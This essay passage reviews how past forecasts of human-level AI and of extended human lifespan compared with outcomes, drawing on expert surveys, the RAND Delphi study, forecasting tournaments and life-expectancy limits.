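The people who published these dates were probably more optimistic than their colleagues. *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie 1973) reports a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. In Muehlhauser's version of the results, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% in more than 50 years.

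AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) puts the median answer at 50 years, or 2022. That is longer than researchers have predicted in most recent surveys, and AI Impacts notes that it conflicts with the usual view of early forecasts as shockingly optimistic. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, pointed out that almost three quarters of the answers could still turn out to be right. The 50 years have since passed, so only the 42% who expected a longer wait can still be right.

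Michie, who ran a machine intelligence department at Edinburgh, wrote that the poll could only record opinions because there was no objective basis for predicting progress.

People are more likely to publish a forecast if its date is surprising, which may explain why the famous forecasts gave much earlier dates than the poll did. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* compares later surveys with public statements by similar people and finds that the surveys give dates about a decade later. Anyone who knows only the famous forecasts will therefore think the field as a whole was more optimistic than it was.

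### Whether AI is always twenty years away

Critics often complain that AI forecasts always put human-level AI about twenty years away. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) tested this on 257 predictions collected for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The predictions went back to 1950, and 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of those 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range.

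Armstrong and Sotala classed 62 predictions as expert. Of these, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the other 33 predictions (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were no better than amateurs at predicting when AI would arrive, and that people should be much less certain about any date for it.

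There are theoretical reasons to expect forecasts of human-level AI to be poor. Psychologists have found that experts judge well when they repeat similar tasks and quickly learn whether they were right. Someone who predicts when human-level AI will arrive is predicting a unique event and may wait decades for feedback.

The comparison of experts with amateurs, however, was based on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the dataset did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column about how people arrived at their dates, in which "expert authority" was one of eight possible entries. Some people, including Kurzweil and Brooks, were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error, and Armstrong re-sorted the predictions, this time by the forecasters' fields.

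| Group | Expected AI in 10 to 25 years | Expected AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups now look quite different, although some are very small. People trying to build AGI were the most optimistic, and people outside the field were the most doubtful. Armstrong still saw a clear preference for 10 to 25 years in every group except "others". The preference is not strong among ordinary AI researchers, because almost three quarters of their predictions fell outside that range.

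The similarity to failed predictions is also weak evidence. A prediction made in 1965 could have failed by 2012 only if it gave a date less than 47 years ahead, so the failed predictions were bound to be fairly short-range.

AI Impacts later cleaned the dataset by removing duplicates, survey results and repeated predictions that the same person had made within ten years. After these removals and a few additions, the dataset had 65 predictions. The six from before 1980 all predicted a wait shorter than the median of 30 years, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time (0.5⁶). This supports the claim that early forecasters were over-optimistic. But most of the 65 predictions were made within twenty years of one another, so the dataset is a poor test of whether people have been saying "twenty years" ever since the 1950s.

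The sample is also narrow. Muehlhauser traced 46 of the 65 predictions to three sources: the earliest AI scientists (5), a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s (18) and a series of interviews from 2011–2012 (23). He suspects that people with different contacts would have found different predictions. Most of the predictions can't be judged yet, because the median predicted date for human-level AI is between 2033 and 2037.

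### The Maes–Garreau law

Some people suspect that forecasters choose dates just early enough for the technology to save their own lives. The writer Kevin Kelly named this the Maes–Garreau law, after Pattie Maes of MIT and Joel Garreau, who wrote a book on radical change. According to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*, Maes collected public forecasts of when people would be able to upload their minds to computers. She found that the dates matched the years the forecasters would turn 70, but nobody kept the data.

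Armstrong and Sotala could test the idea on 55 of the predictions they had collected, for which they estimated the forecaster's life expectancy. Only 12 of the predicted dates (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the dates had been spread evenly from thirty years before the expected death to thirty years after it, about 17% would have fallen that close.

AI Impacts tested the law differently, by checking whether older people expected AI much sooner than younger people, as they would if the law held. In the cleaned dataset, the correlation between a forecaster's age and the predicted wait was −0.017, which is practically zero.

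Fear of death therefore does not seem to influence forecasts of human-level AI much. AI Impacts points out that it could still influence forecasts of technologies that would directly save the forecaster, such as mind uploading. By the same reasoning, it is a more serious concern for forecasts of when a-mortality will be achieved.

### Researchers' forecasts of smaller milestones

Forecasts of many smaller achievements are easier to score than forecasts of human-level AI. In 2016 AI Impacts asked researchers when each of 32 narrow tasks would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible for AI. Levermore (2023) estimated that the researchers had expected about nine of the tasks to be feasible by February 2023, and judged that AI had done ten by then.

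He also calculated a Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability forecast for an event and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Perfect forecasts score 0, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. They would have scored about 0.27 if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected every task sooner by the same factor.

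So the researchers judged the overall pace well, but it is less clear that they knew which tasks AI would achieve first. When Levermore shuffled their forecasts among the tasks, the score worsened to 0.31, which he takes as slight evidence that they did know. But giving every task a 31% chance, the share of tasks that AI actually achieved, would also have scored 0.21, though nobody could have known that share in 2016. A forecaster can therefore score this well just by getting the average right.

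AI progressed faster than the experts expected in writing text and code, and more slowly in games and robotics. They gave a 50% chance that AI would write good simple Python code by 2026, and it did so by early 2023. They gave the same odds to AI beating people at the video game Angry Birds by 2020, and to it folding laundry as well as people by about 2022. Levermore found that it had done neither by February 2023.

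These scores depend on who judges whether a milestone has been met. Researchers gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform professional testers at all Atari games by 2026. According to the blog post *atari early*, this milestone was reached ahead of schedule, but Levermore judged in 2023 that it had not been met.

Later surveys suggest that researchers came to think their forecasts for narrow tasks had been too optimistic. Grace and colleagues compared the forecasts for 18 tasks with those from 2016 and found that 15 had moved later. Over the same period, the forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 14 years earlier, so researchers evidently did not think that delays on particular tasks meant a delay in everything else.

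### Mathematics came much sooner

The researchers' forecasts were least accurate on mathematics. In 2016 they gave even odds that AI would win the Putnam competition, a hard contest for undergraduates, by 2051. They gave the same odds that AI would be able to think up and prove theorems good enough for top journals by 2066. By 2023 they had moved the Putnam date forward to the 2030s.

The 2023 survey also asked about solving a long-standing mathematical problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems. Respondents gave 33 of the survey's 39 tasks at least even odds of being feasible within ten years, but not this one. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium problem about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, less than three years after the survey. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November, and two independent groups confirmed it the next day, according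 to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*.

Even people following events closely did not expect this. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Superforecasters gave a 10% chance that AI or anyone else would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026. In October OpenAI had proved a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating said he never thought he would see such a proof in his lifetime.

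In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis to explain why AI is hard to forecast. They distinguished "grind", which will eventually get done with enough people and money, from insight, which nobody can schedule. They thought the hypothesis's age hinted that no proof was close, but that any forecast would need very wide margins. Their advice about margins turned out to be good. Unpredictable insights can come early, although people tend to think of them as a cause of delay.

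AI may also have made some of this insight closer to routine work. Keating says that mathematicians recognized many ideas in the quasi-Riemann proof that people had considered but had not managed to combine. His first impression of the full proof was that its methods were completely different, so this explanation may not apply to the larger result.

### The forecasting tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a more formal test of forecasters, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. In it, 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the questions were known. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probability that each group had given to what AI went on to achieve.

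| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

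Both groups were too pessimistic, the superforecasters much more so. The four errors are not independent, because faster progress in language models would raise all four results. But a group that gives an average probability of 10% to four events that all then happen has probably misjudged the technology, not just been unlucky.

The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes, and both groups had expected at least 30 times as much. So the participants did not underestimate every technology.

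Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individual participants in both groups did worse than two very simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events or things that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's answers greatly improved accuracy but still did not beat extending the trend.

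That result is encouraging for people who extrapolate METR's time horizons, although they still have to judge which horizon amounts to human-level AI. The institute's later panel of experts also underestimated progress on this measure. By May 2026, AI had nearly reached the time horizon they expected at the end of the year.

### Forecasts for 2025

Forecasters who already expected rapid progress predicted AI's test scores more accurately. Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast several AI-related measures for the end of 2025, and 421 responded. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, which is much faster progress than most researchers expected. Epoch AI helped score their answers.

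| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems (human baseline = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, fixing real software problems | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, professional hacking challenges | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
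| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's main problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasters were almost exactly right on two of the five tests, too high on one and too low on the other two. They were less accurate about AI's effects outside the laboratory, underestimating revenue by almost half and expecting about three times as much public concern as there was.

The revenue forecast was wrong partly because the survey started from an old figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents also expected revenue to double or triple, and it grew 4.8-fold. Even tripling the correct starting figure gives only $19.2 billion.

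A well-known forecast about radiologists failed in the opposite direction. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still train and employ radiologists. AI has become good at finding disease in images, but they also advise other doctors, examine patients and take responsibility for the diagnosis. Hinton has since said that he spoke too broadly and meant only image analysis.

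### From milestones to human-level AI

Past forecasts are hard to correct for because they have erred in both directions. The rule that people always expect AI too soon, drawn from the failures of the 1960s, would have done badly in the 2022 tournament, and the opposite rule would have been wrong about Angry Birds, laundry and radiologists. Adjusting by type of task works better, since recent forecasters have mostly expected progress too late in text, code and mathematics and too early in physical work. But this gives no single correction for HLMI, which includes both kinds of task.

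There is only weak evidence that forecasters who are good at short-range questions are also better at long-range ones. In the tournament, people's accuracy on the 38 questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of the risk of human extinction and other catastrophes. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. Someone can predict next year's test scores correctly and still be wrong about how much those scores matter, so Kurzweil's successful predictions about software and the early grades given to *AI 2027*'s predictions are only limited support for their dates for human-level AI.

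The tournament will provide a more direct test in 2030, though the result will depend on one person's judgement. Participants estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put it at 1% and experts at 9%.

Milestones can also mean less than people expected. Many early AI researchers thought that a machine that played great chess would have the core of human intelligence, so Simon and Newell's prediction seemed like a forecast about thought in general. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, but it could only play chess. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, called a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by an AI the obvious warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. The models that can now prove such theorems are far more general than Deep Blue, but Understanding AI suggests that they might still struggle to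 plan a wedding.

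## How past forecasts of longer life and of distant technology have turned out

Forecasts of longer life have been both too optimistic and too pessimistic. Some scientists expected a treatment for ageing within a few decades, but their predicted dates have repeatedly passed without one. Other experts thought life expectancy was near its limit, but it often passed their proposed limit within a few years. Studies of long-range technology forecasts suggest that people predict computing better than most other technologies, but the evidence comes mainly from much smaller advances than superhuman AI.

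### The RAND study of 1964

In 1963 the RAND Corporation, a Californian research organisation that mainly advised the US military, began asking experts what would happen over the next fifty years. *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) describes the method and results. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions separately, see a summary of everyone's answers and then answer again. Gordon and Helmer also asked experts who disagreed with the majority for their reasons, and showed these to the rest of the panel. They hoped this procedure would stop experts from deferring to the most eminent or persuasive panel member.

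Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Six panels, on subjects such as scientific breakthroughs, automation and space, each went through four rounds. For each possible development, panellists estimated the year by which it would have a 50% chance of happening. The published date is the median of their estimates.

The science panel considered a chemical treatment that would control ageing and extend life by 50 years. By the third round, nearly all the panellists agreed that this would happen and disagreed only about when. Their median date was 2023, according to *Gerontology*, a lecture by the British ageing researcher Alex Comfort (1970).

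That year has passed, and no such treatment exists. But half of the panel expected a later date, and many of them could still be right, because the answers were probably far apart. Gordon and Helmer found that the range covering the middle half of the answers was, on average, about as long as the expected wait for the event, with the median a third of the way along it. For an event expected in 59 years, this gives a range of about 2003 to 2062.

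The automation panel's forecast of an intelligent machine is easier to judge. Gordon and Helmer first asked when computers would become the most significant intelligence on Earth, and at least a quarter of the panel answered "never". They then replaced this with a more precise question, about when a machine could understand standard IQ tests and score above 150. The median answer was 1995, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1985 to 2025. In the last round they explained that "understand" meant only being able to answer questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams. The median moved to 1990 and the range shrank to 1984–2000.

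Machines could not read such a test, including its diagrams, until the 2020s, so the median forecast was more than thirty years too early. The third-round range had just about included the right date, but by the fourth round the panellists agreed more closely and their narrower range excluded it.

The panellists were probably also overconfident. For events they expected by 2000, they typically expected to wait 1.8 times as long for a 90% chance as for a 50% chance. At that ratio, they would have been 90% sure of the high-IQ machine by about 2011.

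The table compares some of the panels' median dates with what happened.

| Development | Median date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A simple, cheap contraceptive, such as a pill | 1970 | Right |
| Widely accepted drugs that change personality | 1983 | Roughly right, if antidepressants count |
| Controlled nuclear fusion as a source of power | 1986 | No fusion plant supplies electricity yet |
| A machine that scores above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 | Not before the 2020s |
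| General immunisation against bacteria and viruses | 1994 | Has not happened |
| Correcting some inherited defects by changing genes | 2000 | Right |
| Controlling ageing, to add 50 years of life | 2023 | Has not happened |

The forecast about inherited defects was very good. In 2000, French doctors reported treating babies with a severe immune deficiency by giving their cells a working copy of the faulty gene. The forecast about infections was much too optimistic, but many people shared it. Time's 1966 essay *The Futurists* reported that nearly all experts expected bacterial and viral diseases to be virtually wiped out by 2000.

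About fifteen people answered each questionnaire, so these dates rest on few opinions. Nearly half of the science panel took part in only one of the four rounds, so some apparent changes of mind may have occurred because different people were answering. The list of respondents' professions includes 20 engineers and 17 physical scientists but has no category for biologists or doctors, though one respondent, the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov, had trained as a biochemist.

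RAND's own later review of the study, *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020), lists automatic translation among the predictions that came true. But Gordon and Helmer's summary of the panels' forecasts had translating machines in use by 1984, decades before they worked well. The review also points out that the world's population grew much sooner than the population panel expected. The panel forecast about 8 billion people in 2100, and there were 7.8 billion by 2020.

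### Treatments for ageing that were due by 2000

Specialists on ageing were more optimistic than the RAND panel. In his February 1970 lecture to Scottish actuaries, Comfort said that simple dietary changes and certain chemicals already made rodents live 20% to 40% longer, and that similar methods would probably work in people.

Researchers had not tried these methods on humans because they would have had to wait 20 or 30 years for enough people to die. Comfort proposed following 100 to 500 people from about the age of 50 and measuring several dozen unrelated signs of ageing, such as skin elasticity, hearing, calcium in the nails and performance on intelligence tests. If nearly all the signs changed more slowly in the treated group over three to five years, those people would probably live longer too. Today's ageing clocks are based on the same reasoning.

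| Forecast by | Year | Forecast | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 1970 | Experiments on slowing ageing in people under way | 1975 |
| Comfort | 1970 | At least one proven way to extend vigorous life by up to 20% | 1990 |
| Panel run by the drug company Smith, Kline and French | By 1970 | A "significant extension" of lifespan by controlling ageing | 1993 (median) |
| Leon Kass | 1971 | 20 to 40 more useful years of life for some people | 2000 |

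None of the three treatments was available by its predicted date, and doctors still have no proven way to slow human ageing. Comfort had said the experiments were "virtually certain" to take place by 1975, but CALERIE, the main human trial of calorie restriction, began more than thirty years after his lecture.

Comfort's forecast for 1990 is harder to score because he made it conditional on "some decent human experimentation", which did not happen. He cannot blame a lack of money for the missing experiments, because he based the forecast on American research funding staying at its existing level, about $40 million a year, and said that more money would bring faster results. De Grey's forecast for mice, by contrast, depended on funding he did not get.

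Kass was unusual in not wanting his forecast to come true. He worked on science policy at the US National Academy of Sciences and wanted society to set limits on new biomedical technology. *Longer life span, mainly for the affluent*, a 1971 newspaper report by Sullivan, describes Kass's fear that only the rich would be able to buy longer lives. Kass had seen the same animal experiments as the optimists, and he too expected them to lead to human treatments within thirty years, provided scientists pursued the research "full tilt". Wishful thinking is therefore not enough to explain the early dates forecast in that period.

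Some forecasts grew bolder without much new evidence. In 1973 the chemist Johan Bjorksten suggested that people might soon live to 140, and four years later he expected life to be extended to 800 years. Fight Aging!'s *Learning From the Past* quotes a 1970s article that presented the change as a sign of how fast the field was moving. The blog, which campaigns for longer life, accepts that the advocates of the 1970s were wrong. It argues that their technology was inadequate and that nobody was likely to provide the enormous sums they needed. In 2009 its author thought the technology had become good enough, and that if his own generation also died too soon, the reason would be a lack of money and persuasion.

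He may be right about the technology, but Comfort also had good reasons to think his own time was different. Both men could point to recent successes in animals that nobody had repeated in people.

### Limits that life expectancy passed

Comfort made the opposite mistake in the same lecture. He thought ordinary medicine could do little more to extend life and that rich countries were "just about hitting" a biological wall, with nearly everyone dying between 70 and 100. He quoted a calculation that curing heart disease, cancer and strokes would add only one and a half to two years to life expectancy at 65.

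Life expectancy in old age kept rising without any treatment for ageing. Oeppen and Vaupel (2002) report in *Broken limits to life expectancy* that a Japanese woman of 65 could expect to live another 13 years in 1950 and another 22 half a century later. Her chance of reaching 100 rose from less than one in 1,000 to one in 20.

Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel compared the limits on life expectancy that experts had proposed with the highest life expectancy of women in any country. That record rose from about 45 years in Sweden in 1840 to almost 85 in Japan, at a nearly constant rate of three months a year. A straight line accounts for 99.2% of the variation. The record later passed every limit they found from 1928 to 1990, on average five years after the limit was published.

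Louis Dublin, a statistician, proposed the first of these limits in 1928, when American life expectancy was about 57. He estimated the lowest death rate that seemed possible at each age and concluded that life expectancy could not rise above 64.75 years. He had no figures for New Zealand, where women outside the Maori population had already reached 65.93 in 1921.

Olshansky, whose 2024 paper argues against radical life extension, made a similar estimate in 1990. Olshansky, Carnes and Cassel (1990), in *In Search of Methuselah*, calculated that death rates would have to fall by 55% at every age for life expectancy to reach 85, and they thought it highly unlikely to go higher. They also wrote that people aged 50 should not expect to live more than another 35 years on average unless there was a major breakthrough in controlling ageing. Life expectancy for Japanese women aged 50 passed another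 35 years in 1996, without such a breakthrough.

| Forecast by | Year | Limit or forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dublin | 1928 | At most 64.75 years at birth | Women in New Zealand had passed it by 1921 |
| Olshansky and colleagues | 1990 | At most 35 more years at age 50 | Japanese women passed it in 1996 |
| Olshansky and colleagues | 1990 | 85 years at birth, for both sexes together | Japanese women passed it in 2002, but Japan as a whole was at about 84 in 2024 |
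| Japanese government | 1997 | 82.95 years in 2050, for both sexes together | Japan passed it by 2013 |

The Japanese government did not mean its forecast as a limit, but Japan reached the life expectancy forecast for 2050 almost forty years early. Such errors matter because governments use these forecasts to plan pensions and health care. Oeppen and Vaupel complain that low official forecasts also mislead people about how much to save, and give politicians an excuse to put off painful reforms.

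American experts were too pessimistic as well. In *A Major National Program Is Needed To Solve The Mysteries Of Aging*, the biologist Denham Harman wrote that the rise in life expectancy had "almost reached an end" in developed countries. American life expectancy had risen from 47.9 years in 1900 to 69.2 in the mid-1950s, then more slowly to 74.9 in 1989. But it rose by another four years over the next 25, about as fast as it had between the mid-1950s and 1989.

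These experts all started with the death rates of their own time and tried to imagine how much lower they could go. They could account for diseases that doctors already knew how to prevent, but not for improvements nobody had thought of yet. Oeppen and Vaupel instead extended the straight-line trend in record life expectancy, which would reach 100 in about sixty years.

Life expectancy has now fallen behind their forecast too. If the trend had continued, record life expectancy would have been about 90 in 2024, but it was about 88, for women in Hong Kong. This fits the recent slowdown in rich countries. A two-year shortfall after 22 years is still a much smaller error than Dublin's. The old limit of 85 has held up fairly well for both sexes combined, so the people who predicted a ceiling were wrong about when progress would slow but may have been right that it would.

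Life expectancy has passed its predicted limits, but this gives little support to forecasts of a-mortality because life expectancy is an average. Jeanne Calment's record for the longest individual life still stands. Oeppen and Vaupel themselves wrote that small yearly gains in life expectancy "will never lead to immortality", and a gain of three months a year is only a quarter of the rate needed for longevity escape velocity.

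### The bet on a 150-year-old

Olshansky's bet with Steven Austad is about the longest individual life, not the average. In 2000 each put $150 into an investment fund. If anyone reaches 150 by 2150, with reliable proof of age and a sound mind, the money goes to Austad or his heirs. Otherwise it goes to Olshansky's heirs. They hoped the original $300 would grow to about $500 million, which would take a return of 10% a year for 150 years. In 2016 they each added another $150.

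The bet remained open in 2026. Nobody alive is over 120, so nobody can turn 150 before 2056, and Olshansky cannot win until 2150. The bet's terms are much clearer than those of most forecasts about ageing, and by accepting equal stakes Austad implied that he thought his chances were at least even. But the bet cannot settle whether anyone will be a-mortal by 2050. A person who stopped ageing that year at 60 would not reach 150 until 2140, and might die in an accident first.

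### Why old forecasts are hard to score

Most forecasts are much vaguer than the bet. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Muehlhauser looked for evidence on whether anyone can forecast ten or more years ahead, but he learned little from past exercises. Many forecasts are too imprecise to judge, and even for precise ones it can be hard to find out what happened. Forecasters rarely say how confident they are, and many have little to gain from being accurate. Most forecasts also can't be compared with a simple rule, such as assuming that a trend will continue, so it is hard to tell whether a correct forecast was difficult or obvious.

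The predictions about ageing have most of these faults. Comfort's "up to 20%" could literally mean 1%, and a strict reader might say that exercise already qualified. Kass did not define a "useful" year of life. Gordon and Helmer admit that perhaps most of their questions were ambiguous, and that they sometimes asked for the exact date of something that would happen gradually.

Past forecasts are also hard to judge because the examples people cite are selected. Muehlhauser notes that most arguments about long-range forecasting are anecdotal, and both believers and sceptics can easily list a few old predictions that support their view. The boldest predictions about ageing, like early ones about AI, are the most likely to be published and remembered. Some biologists in 1970 probably expected no treatment for ageing by 2000 and saw no reason to say so. The failed predictions therefore show that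 leading scientists can be badly wrong about ageing, but not how wrong the whole field was.

### What larger samples show

Some researchers have reduced this problem by scoring a whole list of forecasts. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed a hundred innovations they thought "very likely" before the end of the century. One was postponing ageing, together with limited rejuvenation. Richard Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, found that fewer than half of the hundred had happened in time.

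About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications were correct, but fewer than half were correct in each of the other eight fields. Albright linked the difference to steady improvement in the underlying technology. Anyone who knew in 1967 that computing was getting cheaper every year could work out roughly what it would make possible. Most other fields had no comparable trend.

The direction of the difference is more reliable than its size, because a hundred forecasts in nine fields average only about eleven per field. If computing had an average share of the list, 80% would mean about nine correct forecasts out of eleven, with a 95% confidence interval of 48% to 98%.

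In *An Examination of Factors Affecting Accuracy in Technology Forecasts*, Shannon Fye and colleagues (2013) tested whether nine features of a forecast were related to its accuracy. Only the method and how far ahead the forecast was made had a statistically significant effect. Forecasts from quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, were more accurate than those based on judgement, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. Experts did well at predicting whether something would happen, but quantitative methods gave more accurate dates.

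Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, though they could not tell why from their data. Forecasts put events too early about as often as too late, so shifting every date a few years in the same direction would not have helped. They also found evidence that long-range forecasts did worse than random guessing.

Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti (2018) reached a much more encouraging conclusion in *Long-term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They asked experts to assess forecasts from the 1990s of military technology in 2020, and rated overall accuracy as quite high. Forecasts about collecting and processing information were significantly more accurate than those about physical effects, such as new kinds of weapon. The two studies may disagree partly because it is easier to describe roughly what armies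 will have in 2020 than to predict the year a particular device will appear. Kott and Perconti also studied a small group of writers on one subject, who may have been better forecasters than most.

Researchers have also tested political forecasts to which experts attached probabilities. Philip Tetlock and colleagues (2023), in *Long-range Subjective-probability Forecasts of Slow-motion Variables in World Politics*, examined forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of up to 25 years. They chose things that rarely change, to give the forecasters a fair chance. Specialists beat educated generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster with longer periods on subjects where expertise gave no advantage over a few years.

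Expertise can therefore still improve forecasts that look decades ahead, but only on some subjects. Forecasters could start by checking whether it helps over five years. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI systems were probably now as accurate as skilled human forecasters on short-range questions, but this does not show that they are accurate over decades.

### Whether to trust forecasts of computing more than forecasts of medicine

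Albright, Fye and Kott all found that forecasts about computing or information did better than others. This is some reason to trust a date for superhuman AI more than a date for a-mortality. Similarly, Kurzweil has kept his date for human-level AI but repeatedly moved his dates for longer life.

The three studies are not independent tests, however, because they all cover parts of the same half-century, during which computer chips improved at an unusually regular pace. Someone who expected chips to keep improving would have been right repeatedly for the same reason. The studies would be less relevant if progress came to depend on something less regular, such as new ideas or the supply of electricity.

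Most of the successful forecasts were also about particular uses of computers, such as communications and military sensors. Forecasts of general intelligence from the same period, including the RAND panel's and Herbert Simon's, did badly. Someone in 1967 could have been right about most of Kahn and Wiener's computing innovations and still wrong by decades about AI.

Medicine also has a regular trend, in record life expectancy, and forecasters who followed it did well. From 1928 to 1990, extending that trend would have been more accurate than every expert who proposed a limit. Perhaps the important difference is between forecasts that extend a measured trend and those that require a discovery, rather than between medicine and computing. The RAND panel's correct date for gene therapy is an exception, though one good guess among dozens could easily be luck.

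By this standard, forecasts of superhuman AI fall in the middle, because they extend a measured trend to a target that forecasters have to guess. Forecasts of a-mortality are weaker, because the trend demographers can measure does not lead to a-mortality. De Grey's mouse experiments might eventually supply a better trend, if each new combination of treatments added more months than the last, but he has completed only one experiment so far.
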